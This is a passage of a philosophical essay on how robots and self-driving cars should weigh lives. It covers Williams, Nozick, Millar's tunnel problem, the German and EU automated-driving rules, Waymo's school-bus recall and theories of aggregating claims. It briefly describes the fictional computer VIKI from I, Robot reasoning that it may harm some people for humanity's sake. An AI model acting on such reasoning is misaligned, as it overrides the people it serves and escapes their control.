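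Grau connects this with an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams (not the Williams who described fair innings). In Williams's example, a man can save either his wife or a stranger. If he saves his wife because she is his wife and because morality permits people to save their wives in such cases, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably hope that the first reason was enough. Williams thought that impartial theories such as utilitarianism cut people off from the attachments that make their lives their own.

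A utilitarian could reply that the husband doesn't need to calculate. She might judge his action by its results and still advise him to act out of love, perhaps because loving people make the world happier. Grau answers that this permission is also troubling, because the utilitarian approves of the rescue for its benefits to everyone, while the husband cares about his wife.

But Williams's argument doesn't explain why Sarah should have come first. The husband is attached to one of the two people in danger, whereas Sarah was a stranger to both Spooner and the robot. She was "somebody's baby", and her father might have gone straight to her without considering the odds, but that doesn't mean a rescuer who knew neither her nor Spooner should have done the same.

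Spooner doesn't ignore the odds completely, either. He says that 11% was "more than enough", which implies that some smaller chance would not have been. He may have in mind a threshold, such as helping the child whenever her chance is at least 10%. This would be easy to program, but it has odd results. The robot would help a child with an 11% chance over an adult who was certain to live if helped, which implies that her life has more than nine times the weight of the adult's, yet it would give no priority to a child with a 9% chance.

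Grau doubts that Williams's objection applies to robots. The objection depends on a conflict between impartial morality and a person's own commitments, and designers can largely decide whether a robot has any commitments. A robot without a wife, friends or plans would not betray anyone by calculating which action does the most good. Grau also suggests that it might be wrong to give a robot a life of its own and then require it to set that life aside whenever doing so would increase the total good.

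A robot's owner may have commitments, though. Goodall asks who would buy a car that might protect a stranger at the expense of the buyer's family. He thinks ethics would probably require a car to value everyone equally, but he worries that carmakers could hide a preference for passengers inside a neural network. Investigators might find it only by studying crashes over a long period. A robot that a father sends into the river has no daughter of its own to put first, as Grau's argument shows, but the argument doesn't settle whether the robot should put the father's daughter first because he would.

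The robot's lack of attachments also doesn't answer every objection to utilitarianism. Grau distinguishes Williams's complaint, which concerns the person who acts, from complaints on behalf of the people affected. If a robot sacrifices an unwilling person because others will gain more, it treats the others' gains as if they could make up for that person's loss. Grau thinks this violates the person's rights whether a human or a machine does it, and that engineers can't remove the wrong by building the robot differently.

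## Rights as limits on weighing lives

Grau's complaint on behalf of the person sacrificed comes from a longer argument about what people owe each other. That argument starts from the fact that people are separate and concludes that nobody may impose certain harms on one person to benefit others, however large the benefit.

### From separate persons to limits on harm

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls observed that one person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. For example, she might let a dentist drill her tooth today to avoid worse pain next month. Rawls argued that utilitarianism applies the same reasoning to a whole society, as though its members were one person, and so doesn't take seriously the fact that they are separate people.

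If people are separate, one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. A dental patient benefits from the treatment that hurts her, but a bystander whom a car kills to save pedestrians gets nothing in return, whether the car saves five or fifty of them.

Robert Nozick built on this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that there are only individual people, each with one life, and that society is not a being that can accept a sacrifice for its own good. He concluded that rights impose limits, which he called side constraints, that protect each person from harm unless she consents to it. In *I, Robot*, the computer VIKI reasons in the way Nozick rejected. According to Grau, it comes to read the First Law as protecting humanity as a whole, and it justifies harming some people for the sake of everyone.

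The step from uncompensated losses to constraints is the weakest part of the argument. The five pedestrians are separate people too, and if the car stays in its lane and kills them, the bystander's survival does not compensate them. Nozick therefore needs another premise, such as the Kantian idea that nobody may use a person merely as a means to other people's ends. Rawls used the separateness of persons differently, asking which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it.

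A side constraint also differs from a goal. A robot whose goal was to minimize violations of rights would kill one innocent person if this stopped a murderer from killing two. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it, because a constraint limits what the robot itself may do. If a planner gives hitting a bystander a penalty of 1,000 points, a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it. To apply a constraint, the planner would delete every path that crosses the pavement before comparing the rest, so that no benefit could lead it to choose such a path.

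### What the limits rule out

Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches a group of children. A side constraint would forbid the car from steering into a cyclist to slow itself down, because that would be using the cyclist's body as a brake.

Swerving to avoid five people in the road and killing a man on the pavement is harder to classify. The car doesn't use him, since the swerve would save the five even if he weren't there. But it directs a danger at someone who was safe from it, and many people think his rights forbid that too. Philosophers disagree about this case, and some have changed their minds. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make trolley problems famous, first thought that a bystander could permissibly turn a trolley away from five people and onto one, but in 2008 she argued that he could not.

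If the car must hit either a child or an adult in the road, a constraint has the same problem as the First Law. A planner that deleted every path that kills somebody would have none left. The engineers would then have to add a fallback, such as braking in a straight line, and the constraint doesn't determine which one.

In a pure rescue like the one in the film, the constraint doesn't forbid either choice, because Sarah's death plays no part in saving Spooner. The robot would have saved him the same way if she had not been in the river. It would violate the constraint only if it did something more, such as pushing Spooner off a floating plank because Sarah needed it. Both may have a right to be rescued, but if the robot can reach only one, that right doesn't determine whom it should save. Someone who believes in strong rights can therefore let the robot save the person more likely to survive,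 put the child first, or choose at random.

### The child at the tunnel

The philosopher Jason Millar devised the tunnel problem, described in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child tries to run across, trips, and falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

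Millar thinks there is no right answer that designers could apply to everyone, so the important question is who should choose. He compares the choice to an end-of-life decision. Doctors let a cancer patient decide whether to have chemotherapy, and imposing it on her would be paternalistic. He argues that designers should often let a car's users choose what it will do in the same way. A very old driver might always choose to die to save a child, while others might choose not to swerve. Millar accepts that asking about every possible crash would be impractical, and would ask only about the most serious choices.

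This comparison leaves out the child, since a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, but a passenger who tells her car not to swerve decides that someone else will die. A reader of the Oxford blog Practical Ethics suggested a closer comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Most patients would choose themselves. The reader concluded that the car's owner should not make this decision alone and that governments would have to regulate it.

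A passenger's right to her own life seems to let her give it up without giving her any authority over the child's. By the same reasoning, the child's parents have no authority over the passenger's life. Neither side should therefore decide alone, but this leaves open what a regulator should decide.

Roger Crisp suggested in the blog post that cars should kill their users in such cases, other things being equal. People disagree about whether a driver may hit the child to save herself, but few would say she acts wrongly if she turns the wheel and dies. Turning the wheel is therefore less likely to be wrong.

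This argument is stronger for a driver than for a car. As another reader replied, people who admire a voluntary sacrifice may not approve of a forced one. A third pointed out that the passenger could also be a child. Crisp himself worried that someone might deliberately step in front of a car to make it swerve. He thought that if cars could not tell such people from innocent ones, perhaps they should all be programmed to keep going, which would kill the child in the tunnel case.

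### Constraints when nobody knows who will die

In the tunnel problem, it is certain who will die under each option. A real planner has only probabilities, which are awkward for anyone who believes in absolute constraints. If a car may never do anything that might kill an innocent person, it can never drive, because every trip carries some risk. Requiring the car to minimize that risk before considering anything else has much the same effect, since staying parked is almost always safest.

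Frank Jackson and Michael Smith developed this difficulty in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. If he intends to kill them, shooting him is a permissible defense of others. If he is innocent, an absolute rule against killing the innocent forbids it. The person with the gun knows only the probability that the skier is innocent.

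An absolutist could allow the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below some threshold, such as 5%. Jackson and Smith then add a second skier, who threatens another ten people on another slope. The chance of innocence can be below the threshold for each skier while the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it. The rule seems to permit each shot but forbid taking both.

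The same thing can happen with a car. Suppose a rule permits any maneuver with at most a 5% chance of killing someone. Two maneuvers at 4% each would pass. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills someone is:

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.8%

A planner that checks each maneuver separately would allow both, while one that checks them as a single path would reject them. Self-driving cars revise their plans many times a second, so engineers would have to decide what counts as one maneuver. If they divided a swerve with a 20% chance of killing someone into ten short steps, each step would have about a 2.2% chance and would pass.

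Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that constraints protect particular people. If the two maneuvers endanger two different people, each faces a 4% risk and neither faces the combined 7.8%. The combined risk violates a constraint only if risks can be added across people, and defenders of constraints already reject that kind of addition.

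This reply has two problems. If both maneuvers endanger the same child, her combined risk is 7.8%, so the rule has to add up all the risks the car imposes on her, and perhaps those from other cars too. If each maneuver endangers a different person, the rule doesn't limit the total number of expected deaths. A fleet that exposed 1,000 children to a 4% risk each would kill 40 of them on average without crossing the threshold.

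A much lower threshold would prevent that, but it is hard to choose one without asking what the risk is for. Most people would let an ambulance take a risk that they wouldn't allow a taxi to take. If the threshold rises with the benefit, the constraint begins to work like a heavy weight that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Sven Ove Hansson (2003) suggested another test, which allows a person to be exposed to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The risk that cars pose to adults who both walk and drive might easily pass this test. A child benefits less from cars than these adults do, although she may ride to school in one.

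### A German ruling on innocent passengers

A German federal law allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that someone was about to use as a weapon against people on the ground, a decision that would be made in haste and under uncertainty. The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, declared this power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

The court held that if the state killed innocent passengers and crew to save others, it would treat them as mere objects, violating their right to life and their human dignity. Treating someone as an object in this sense is broader than using them as a means. Shooting down the plane would protect people on the ground just as well if the plane carried no passengers, so the passengers' deaths are not a means of saving anyone.

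The government's defenders argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court answered that the constitution protects each life equally "regardless of the duration of their physical existence". A count of life-years would have given the passengers almost no weight. The court also rejected the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down, calling it a "preposterous fiction". It accepted that the state must protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

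Organizations of pilots and cabin crew had told the court that officials would have to act within minutes or seconds, mostly on suspicion. The court thought it especially unacceptable to kill innocent people deliberately under such uncertainty. It held that shooting down an unmanned plane, or one carrying only the attackers, would not violate dignity. However, it voided the whole provision because the federal government lacked the power to enact it.

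The ruling limits what a legislature may authorize. The court left open how criminal law should treat someone who shot the plane down anyway, and it didn't consider a choice between two people who are both in a car's path.

German lawmakers later dealt with a choice closer to the robot's at the river. Under a 2022 law on scarce intensive-care beds in a pandemic, doctors had to choose by patients' current, short-term chances of survival and could not count age or remaining life expectancy as such. A robot following that rule would have saved Spooner. The constitutional court voided the law in 2025, again because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it.

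### What the rules for driverless cars forbid

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister and chaired by the former constitutional court judge Udo Di Fabio, issued 20 recommended rules. They call first for cars that avoid dilemmas altogether, for instance by driving defensively. If a crash is unavoidable, a car should accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. The commission recognized that this could backfire, for example if a car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill, but it preferred a rule that engineers could implement.

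For unavoidable accidents, the commission's ninth rule prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which means justifying one person's death by the lives it would save. But under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

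The commission compared programming cars to minimize victims to vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and everyone's risk falls. Engineers could defend such a program in the same way if it reduced every road user's risk equally. But once particular people were in danger, the commission still ruled out sacrificing one of them to save several.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a program steers toward the smaller group and so lowers most people's yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 8. The risk for people who usually walk alone might rise to 11, because they would so often be the smaller group. A child who walks to school alone could then be worse off under a program that saves lives overall. The commission also failed to agree about cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how to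 save the most.

The commission's position on the tunnel problem is also incomplete. In a similar case, a car on a hillside road meets several children and can avoid them only by going over a cliff. The commission said that passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves, but also that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. It did not say whether a child playing in the road counts as involved.

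Parliament put part of this into law in 2021 by amending the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), Germany's Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weight the lives differently based on personal characteristics. The section has no rule about numbers of people.

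The European Union adopted a similar ban in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The ban applies when a risk to human life is unavoidable (Comenius Blog, *Top priority*). The regulation also bars vehicles from putting the lives of people inside ahead of the lives of those outside. This seems to rule out a setting that always protects the passenger, which some of Millar's drivers would choose. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March, and the changes include new requirements for manufacturers' arrangements with their suppliers.

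### Whether the bans cover injury estimates

The planner described earlier used age only to estimate injuries. It hit a 10-year-old rather than a 75-year-old because the 75-year-old was three times as likely to die. Whether that use of age would be legal depends on how courts interpret the bans.

The German act and the EU regulation both prohibit "weighting". On a narrow reading, this covers only the last term in the planner's calculation, the weight of a life, so the planner could still use age to estimate the chance of death. The German act gives this reading some support because it also requires a system designed to reduce harm, and taking fragility into account helps a system do that.

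On a broader reading, the planner gives the older person three times as much protection because of his age, however its programmers describe the numbers. The commission's wording supports this reading, since a ban on "any distinction" by age or physical constitution seems to include estimates of frailty. But the commission also wanted cars programmed to treat deaths as worse than injuries, which requires some estimate of how badly people will be hurt.

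The safest way to comply is to use the same injury estimate for people of every age, as Geisslinger and colleagues do. A planner could still consider impact speed, or whether someone is on foot or inside another car, because these are facts about the situation. A motorcycle helmet is harder to classify. It isn't on the commission's list, so the rule might not protect Goodall's careful motorcyclist.

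These bans apply only when harm to someone is unavoidable. A car may still recognize a child and, because she is a child, slow down or predict that she will run after a ball.

### Laws that demand more care

Traffic law often requires such caution. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to avoid endangering children, older people or people who need help, particularly by slowing down and being ready to brake. Under Austria's *Straßenverkehrsordnung 1960* (1960), drivers may normally trust other people to follow the traffic rules, but not if they have to assume that someone is a child, has a white cane, or is plainly unable to understand the danger.

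These duties protect children without ranking their lives. The German rule requires drivers to take the same extra care around a 10-year-old and a 75-year-old, and a driver can slow down for both. Taken literally, a duty to exclude all danger would forbid driving past a school, just as an absolute ban on risk would. In practice, it requires very great care when a driver sees a child or has reason to expect one.

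German civil law also exempts children under 7 from liability for damage they cause, and children under 10 from liability for accidents with motor vehicles unless they act intentionally. A nine-year-old who is hit by a car after running into the road therefore doesn't have her compensation reduced for carelessness. To be consistent with this law, a planner that gave less protection to people who break traffic rules would need an exception for young children.

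Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard of care by requiring safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In the United States, NHTSA is applying a similar idea in Santa Monica by investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school. If it was not, the fault lies in how it drove in the seconds before the child appeared.

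### Waymo and the school buses

American law is stricter around school buses. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Drivers must stop even if the road looks clear.

An expected-value calculation could give a different answer. Suppose passing a bus has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a child. If her life is valued at $13.0 million, the figure CPSC uses, the expected harm is 13 cents. Waiting 30 seconds costs about 17 cents if someone's time is worth $20 an hour, so by this calculation the car should pass. If her life were valued at twice as much, the car should wait. The risk and delay are invented, but the example shows why a legislature might prefer a fixed rule to a calculation by each driver.

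Waymo's cars broke the rule against passing a stopped school bus partly because their software weighed it against something else. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it near students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency opened an investigation that October and thought there had likely been earlier incidents.

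Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do, some that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be in its way and drove on. Waymo's update, which reached every affected car by November 17, was supposed to keep them from prioritizing clear passage for the bus over their duty to wait.

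The company linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. Austin's school district had counted 20 incidents by December 1, at least one of them after the update. According to CBS News, the district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and the district said Waymo refused.

Following a fixed rule also depends on recognizing when it applies. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, in which a Waymo was the first oncoming vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car's system prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, though there was no crash.

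Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Austin's schools reported thousands of such violations that school year, and officials said most involved human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. These violations matter for estimating the total danger to children, and a city might reasonably prefer a fleet that breaks the rule less often than people do. But if the duty to stop is a constraint, other drivers' violations don't give a car permission to pass.

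NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into whether the update worked covers 2,895 vehicles, Reuters reports.

### When lane position decides

Careful driving makes forced choices rarer, but a ban on weighing lives doesn't settle what a car should do when one occurs. If the car must hit either a child or an adult and may not consider who they are, the outcome will depend on something else, such as which lane the car is already in. Critics object that this is no better than choosing between them, because a child who dies because she was in the left lane loses as much as one who dies because an engineer gave her life less weight.

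A defender of the ban can reply that the two children have different complaints, because only the second can say that the engineer treated her as worth less than somebody else. A fixed default, such as braking in the lane, also lets people know where they are safe, so pedestrians can stand on the pavement without wondering whether a car will calculate that hitting them is best.

But who is in a car's lane is not always a matter of chance. Children are more likely than adults to run into a road without looking, so a car that always stays in its lane may hit them more often. In the tunnel problem, it kills the child every time. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 forced choices and find that braking in the lane hits a child in 600 of them, while swerving hits a child in 400. If they choose braking, they knowingly accept that the car will hit children more often, even though their code doesn't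 use age.

They have a good reason to accept it if swerving would hit people on the pavement, whom the car wasn't endangering, but no such reason if both people are in the road and equally exposed. The engineers might then choose whichever default hits fewer children. The car would not use anyone's age at run time, so the default might satisfy the wording of the German and EU bans. But the engineers would have weighed lives by age at design time, which the bans seem meant to prevent.

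## Adding up the claims of different people

Engineers who prefer a default that hits 400 children to one that hits 600 assume that hitting more children is worse than hitting fewer. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denied this assumption, though it seems too obvious to need an argument. If he was right, the total a machine gets by adding up expected deaths has no moral importance.

### Whether the numbers count

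Taurek borrowed Foot's case of the scarce drug, in which one patient, David, needs all of it and five others need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asked whom they are worse for. He argued that David's own death is worse for David, and that each of the five would lose only his own life, however many people died with him.

Taurek thought that adding made sense for objects. If a collector can carry either five paintings or one out of a burning house, and all six are equally valuable, she takes the five because together they are worth more to her. But Taurek cared about a death because of what the person would lose, and he thought nobody suffered the combined loss of several deaths. If he had to choose between saving five people and saving one, he would therefore toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and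 he would do the same with fifty people on one side.

Taurek also argued that David would do nothing wrong by taking the drug if it belonged to him, even though five strangers would die. Taurek concluded that another owner could also give it to David, so nobody has a general duty to save the five.

Parfit (1978) replied in *Innumerate Ethics* that David's permission covers only his own life. Many people think that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but that a bystander who could save either without losing anything should save the life. Taurek's argument does not allow for this difference, and he accepted that the bystander could save the arm. Parfit's reply is even stronger if the bystander is a robot, which has no arm, life or friend of its own to favor.

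Parfit also thought it made sense to add up suffering across people. Fifty headaches involve more suffering than one if the same person has them all, even though she never feels fifty at once. He saw no reason why this should change if fifty people had one each. And he thought that saving the five treats people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Taurek could accept that the total exists and still deny that it should determine who lives. He would then have to say that a million people in pain is no worse than one person in pain. The only other person Parfit could think of who believed this was the writer C. S. Lewis.

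Taurek did allow numbers to matter in one kind of case, which resembles a public rescue robot. In his example, a volcano threatens an island with many people at its north end and a few at its south end, and the coast guard has one ship. If the islanders bought the ship together without knowing where they would be, they could all agree to a policy of saving the larger group, because it gives each of them the best chance. But if the same minority always lives in the south, the policy gives them less for their money, and Taurek thought they could reasonably insist on a fairer one. Children who walk to school alone are in a similar position if cars steer toward the smaller group.

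Parfit thought the larger group should pay the smaller group's share. He argued that if paying entitled people to a coin toss, a man who had paid could demand a coin toss between saving five lives and saving his umbrella. Parfit's solution works better for islanders who are splitting a bill than for children, who pay nothing and whose only stake is their safety.

### Whether another life can break a tie

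T. M. Scanlon wanted to justify saving the larger group without adding up different people's claims. In his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and only individuals' objections count, considered one at a time. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett, 2009) sets out Scanlon's argument with three people. If a rescuer can save Alan or Bob but not both, their claims balance and she may save either. Now suppose Christine will die too, and the rescuer can save her along with Bob. If the rescuer were still allowed to save Alan alone, Christine could complain that her life had made no difference. Scanlon concludes that Christine's claim must break the tie.

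Otsuka (2000) objected in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* that this reintroduces adding up people's claims. Christine's claim alone would only tie with Alan's, as Bob's does. Her claim breaks the tie only when the rescuer considers it together with Bob's, which is an appeal to the claims of a group.

Doggett doubts that Christine has the complaint at all. If the rescuer may save either side, Christine's presence still makes some difference, because the rescuer may now save her and must do so if saving Bob. Scanlon's own rule also has the feature he objects to, because adding a fourth person, Diane, to Bob and Christine's side wouldn't change which side the rescuer has to save. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that his treatment of the problem was the part of his book he liked least.

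Comparing people only in pairs can also leave a rescuer with no acceptable choice, as Otsuka showed in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. For each of three patients, one pill restores both arms and more pills do nothing. For the fourth patient, each pill restores one limb. The doctor considers giving all three pills to the fourth patient. Moving one pill to another patient would restore two limbs instead of one, so she moves it, and for the same reason she moves the other two to the remaining patients. But she then compares this new plan with her original one, which would restore three of the fourth patient's limbs, while the new plan would restore only two for each of the others. His claim is therefore stronger than any one of theirs, and she should return to the original plan.

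A machine that followed this method would repeat the same loop until something stopped it. Its engineers would have to add a stopping rule, and that rule would determine who got the pills. Adding up limbs avoids the loop because six are better than three.

### Claims too small to count

Limited aggregation is a middle position between adding up all claims and adding up none. On this view, many smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. Kamm holds that a healthy person has a duty to put up with a sore throat to save someone's life. If each person has that duty, she argues, no number of sore throats can outweigh the life.

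*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) turned this into a procedure. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. The rescuer discards every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing against it, then adds up the remaining claims on each side according to their strength and helps the side with the larger total.

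In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) decides which claims are too weak to count against a life by asking what a person could permissibly do for herself. Someone about to become paraplegic may use her own resources to prevent it, even if a stranger dies whom she could have saved instead. Paraplegia therefore counts when weighed against death, and preventing enough cases of it can take priority over saving a life. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a mild headache, so headaches never count against a life. In an online survey of 532 people, 64% answered that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a life but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% would save the life in both cases, and about 5% thought that enough headaches could outweigh it. Most respondents had some connection with philosophy, and Voorhoeve doesn't regard them as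 representative.

Kamm argues in one of her books that even 10,000 people's claims to avoid paraplegia cannot outweigh one person's claim to avoid death. In *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve calls this view absurd as a policy for a health service.

A harder case is a rescue robot that can either dig out a child who will otherwise die or clear a staircase so that a crowd can escape without breaking their legs. If a person may refuse to have her leg broken to save a child, broken legs are relevant to the child's death. If each claim is also a thousandth as strong as the child's, the robot should clear the staircase for more than 1,000 people. If she may not refuse, it should save the child however large the crowd is. So what the robot should do when the crowd is 10,000 people depends on how much one person has to sacrifice for another, which people have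 long disagreed about. It may also depend on the child's age, because a child with decades ahead of her has a stronger claim than an older person with a few years left, and a smaller harm might be relevant to the older person's death but not to the child's.

Short delays are easier to judge. Everyone is morally required to wait 20 seconds if waiting would save a child's life, so no number of such delays can outweigh her death.

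The procedure gives odd results when one decision settles two conflicts. Suppose that a death has a strength of 100, a lost arm 20 and a broken ankle 2, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. A rescuer should prevent 25 broken ankles rather than two lost arms (50 against 40), and six lost arms rather than one death (120 against 100). But if she must help either both winning groups or both losing groups, the ankles compete with a death and are too weak to count. That leaves six lost arms (120) against a death and two lost arms (140), so she should help the groups that lost before. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, a reply to the philosopher Joe Horton, accepts that limited aggregation can't avoid such reversals but denies that they are devastating.

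### Twenty seconds outside a school

An example with invented figures helps show how these views differ. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars passes schools on 10 million trips a year. A lower speed adds 20 seconds to each trip, about what a car loses by covering 335 meters at 15 mph instead of 25. The delays total about 55,600 hours a year. The lower speed also prevents one expected child death a year, spread evenly over a million children, so each child's yearly risk of dying falls by one in a million.

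At $20 an hour, the delays cost $1.1 million. CPSC values a life at $13.0 million, so the total favors the lower speed by nearly twelve to one. Counting in years gives much the same answer, because the delays add up to 55,600 hours, or 6.3 years, and a 10-year-old has an average of 69.5 years left.

Limited aggregation also favors the lower speed if the rescuer compares the child's death with each delay separately. But the two methods would give different answers if saving one child meant slowing more than 117 million trips. The delays would then cost more than $13.0 million, so the total would favor driving faster, while limited aggregation would still favor the lower speed.

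That looks like a strong protection for children, but its limit is unclear. If cutting the speed from 15 mph to 10 saved one more child, the same reasoning would require it, and then a cut to 5. The limit presumably comes when the delays are no longer trivial to anyone. A commuter who passes schools 400 times a year already loses more than two hours. Engineers therefore have to decide whether a passenger's claim is based on the delay from one trip or all the delay the policy causes her.

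### Before and after anyone knows who is hurt

So far the comparison has been ex post, between delays and the death of whichever child is killed. Judged ex ante, the higher speed gives each of a million children an extra one-in-a-million risk of death. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging ex ante, which fits Scanlon's theory because each person can still object only on her own behalf.

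Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a limp. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none, so about 1,000 would die. If that small risk of death is better for each child than a certain limp, Frick thinks doctors may use the second vaccine. A third vaccine would fully protect 999,000 children, but the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes, would certainly die. About as many children would die as with the second vaccine, but these 1,000 have a much stronger complaint than a child with a limp would, so doctors should use the first vaccine instead of the third.

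In the fleet example, a one-in-a-million chance of 69.5 years is worth about 37 minutes of expected life. A passenger who makes 10 of the trips loses 3 minutes and 20 seconds, so the child's claim is stronger. But if 25,000 commuters make the same 10 million trips, 400 each, every commuter loses 2 hours and 13 minutes, and each commuter's claim is stronger than the child's. The table shows how the verdict changes with the method. It assumes that delays are relevant to tiny risks of death, since people often accept such risks to save a few minutes, but that delays are not relevant to death itself.

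| Method | 10 million trips, 10 per passenger | 10 million trips, 400 per passenger | 200 million trips, 10 per passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | Slower | Slower | Faster |
| Strongest single claim, ex ante | Slower | Faster | Slower |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Slower | Slower | Faster |
| Strongest single claim, ex post | Slower | Slower | Slower |
| Limited aggregation, ex post | Slower | Slower | Slower |

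The second column is awkward for anyone who relies only on the strongest claim ex ante. On that view, concentrating the delays on fewer people makes the faster speed the right one, even though the total hours lost and the expected deaths stay the same. Frick doesn't think such claims are all that matters, so he could still appeal to the number of deaths.

Critics of ex ante views have focused on identified victims. Suppose engineers discover that the cars' detectors fail for only one child in the city, a girl whose walking frame the software misclassifies as a shopping cart, and that at the higher speed a car will certainly kill her. On ex ante views, her claim is as strong as a claim can be, and the fleet must slow down no matter how many trips are affected. If a million children instead shared the risk of that one death, the fleet might not have to. Suikkanen objects in *Ex Ante and Ex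 Post Contractualism* that ex ante views treat irrelevant information about who the victim is as morally important. Engineers might even avoid a duty to slow the cars by not checking which children their detectors miss.

Frick limits how far a small risk beforehand can excuse what happens later. Under his decomposition test, a procedure is justified only if each action in it can be justified at the moment someone performs it. This matters for machines because people choose the rule before the machine applies it. If a car detects a child and drives on toward her, that action cannot be justified to her on the grounds that, when engineers wrote the code, her chance of being there was only one in a million. Driving at a cautious speed passes the test more easily, because even at the time of each trip it exposes any one child to very little danger.

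The economist Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that people should decide as they would with full information. If the engineers knew that the higher speed would kill a particular child, they would slow the cars down, whichever child it was. So they already know what they would decide if they learned the victim's name, and not knowing it gives them no reason to decide differently.

This argument works best when somebody is certain to die. With one expected death a year and independent risks, there is about a 37% chance that no child would die in a given year even at the higher speed. If engineers knew that no child would die that year, they would have no reason to slow down. Over ten years, the chance of no deaths falls to about 1 in 22,000, so the argument applies almost perfectly to a speed that the company intends to keep.

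Ex post views have their own problem with small risks. Zameska explains that, on these views, an outcome counts in full however improbable it is. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing a child would then count as heavily as a certainty, which would rule out most driving. Suikkanen proposes considering both the harm that occurs and the risks people have to live with. Bastian Steuwer thinks nobody has yet defined the ex post version of limited aggregation well enough for it to be a real alternative to the ex ante version.

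The ex ante view also makes it hard to explain why the company owes anything to the parents of a child who dies, if the speed was justified to every child beforehand. Most people would expect the company to compensate them even if the speed had been reasonable. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises this problem for useful but risky activities in general.

### One trip or a billion

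Horton (2020) argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that no version of limited aggregation can deal adequately with risk. The problem arises when someone makes many decisions that each carry a small risk, because limited aggregation can permit each decision but forbid all of them together. Suppose roads become so safe that slowing down prevents one child's death in a billion trips. On a single trip, slowing down gives a child about 2.2 seconds of expected life and delays a passenger by 20 seconds. It seems reasonable to keep going, and the same reasoning applies to every other trip. But over a billion trips, a child can be expected to die so that other people can each save 20 seconds, which limited aggregation forbids when it compares the death with the delays.

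Someone who adds up every claim avoids this conflict. The billion delays total about 634 years, far more than the child would have lived, so driving faster is right for one trip and for all of them. But many people accept limited aggregation because they reject that conclusion.

Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises even when no risk is involved. The conflict comes from principles that link how we should judge a series of choices to how we should judge its parts, and Wu thinks these principles are false. They conflict, for example, with common beliefs about what people may refuse. A woman may be free to turn down any one charity's appeal without being free to turn down every appeal she ever receives.

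This reply seems to suit drivers better than engineers, because a driver chooses her speed afresh on every trip, while an engineer who sets a speed for a billion trips makes one choice and is responsible for all of them. The decision can still be divided into separate choices, as when twenty companies each set a speed for part of the traffic, or when one company raises its speed slightly in each software update. A regulator could reasonably treat the separate choices in either case as one policy.

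### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the most famous argument for adding up everyone's good in 1955. His theorem has three premises:

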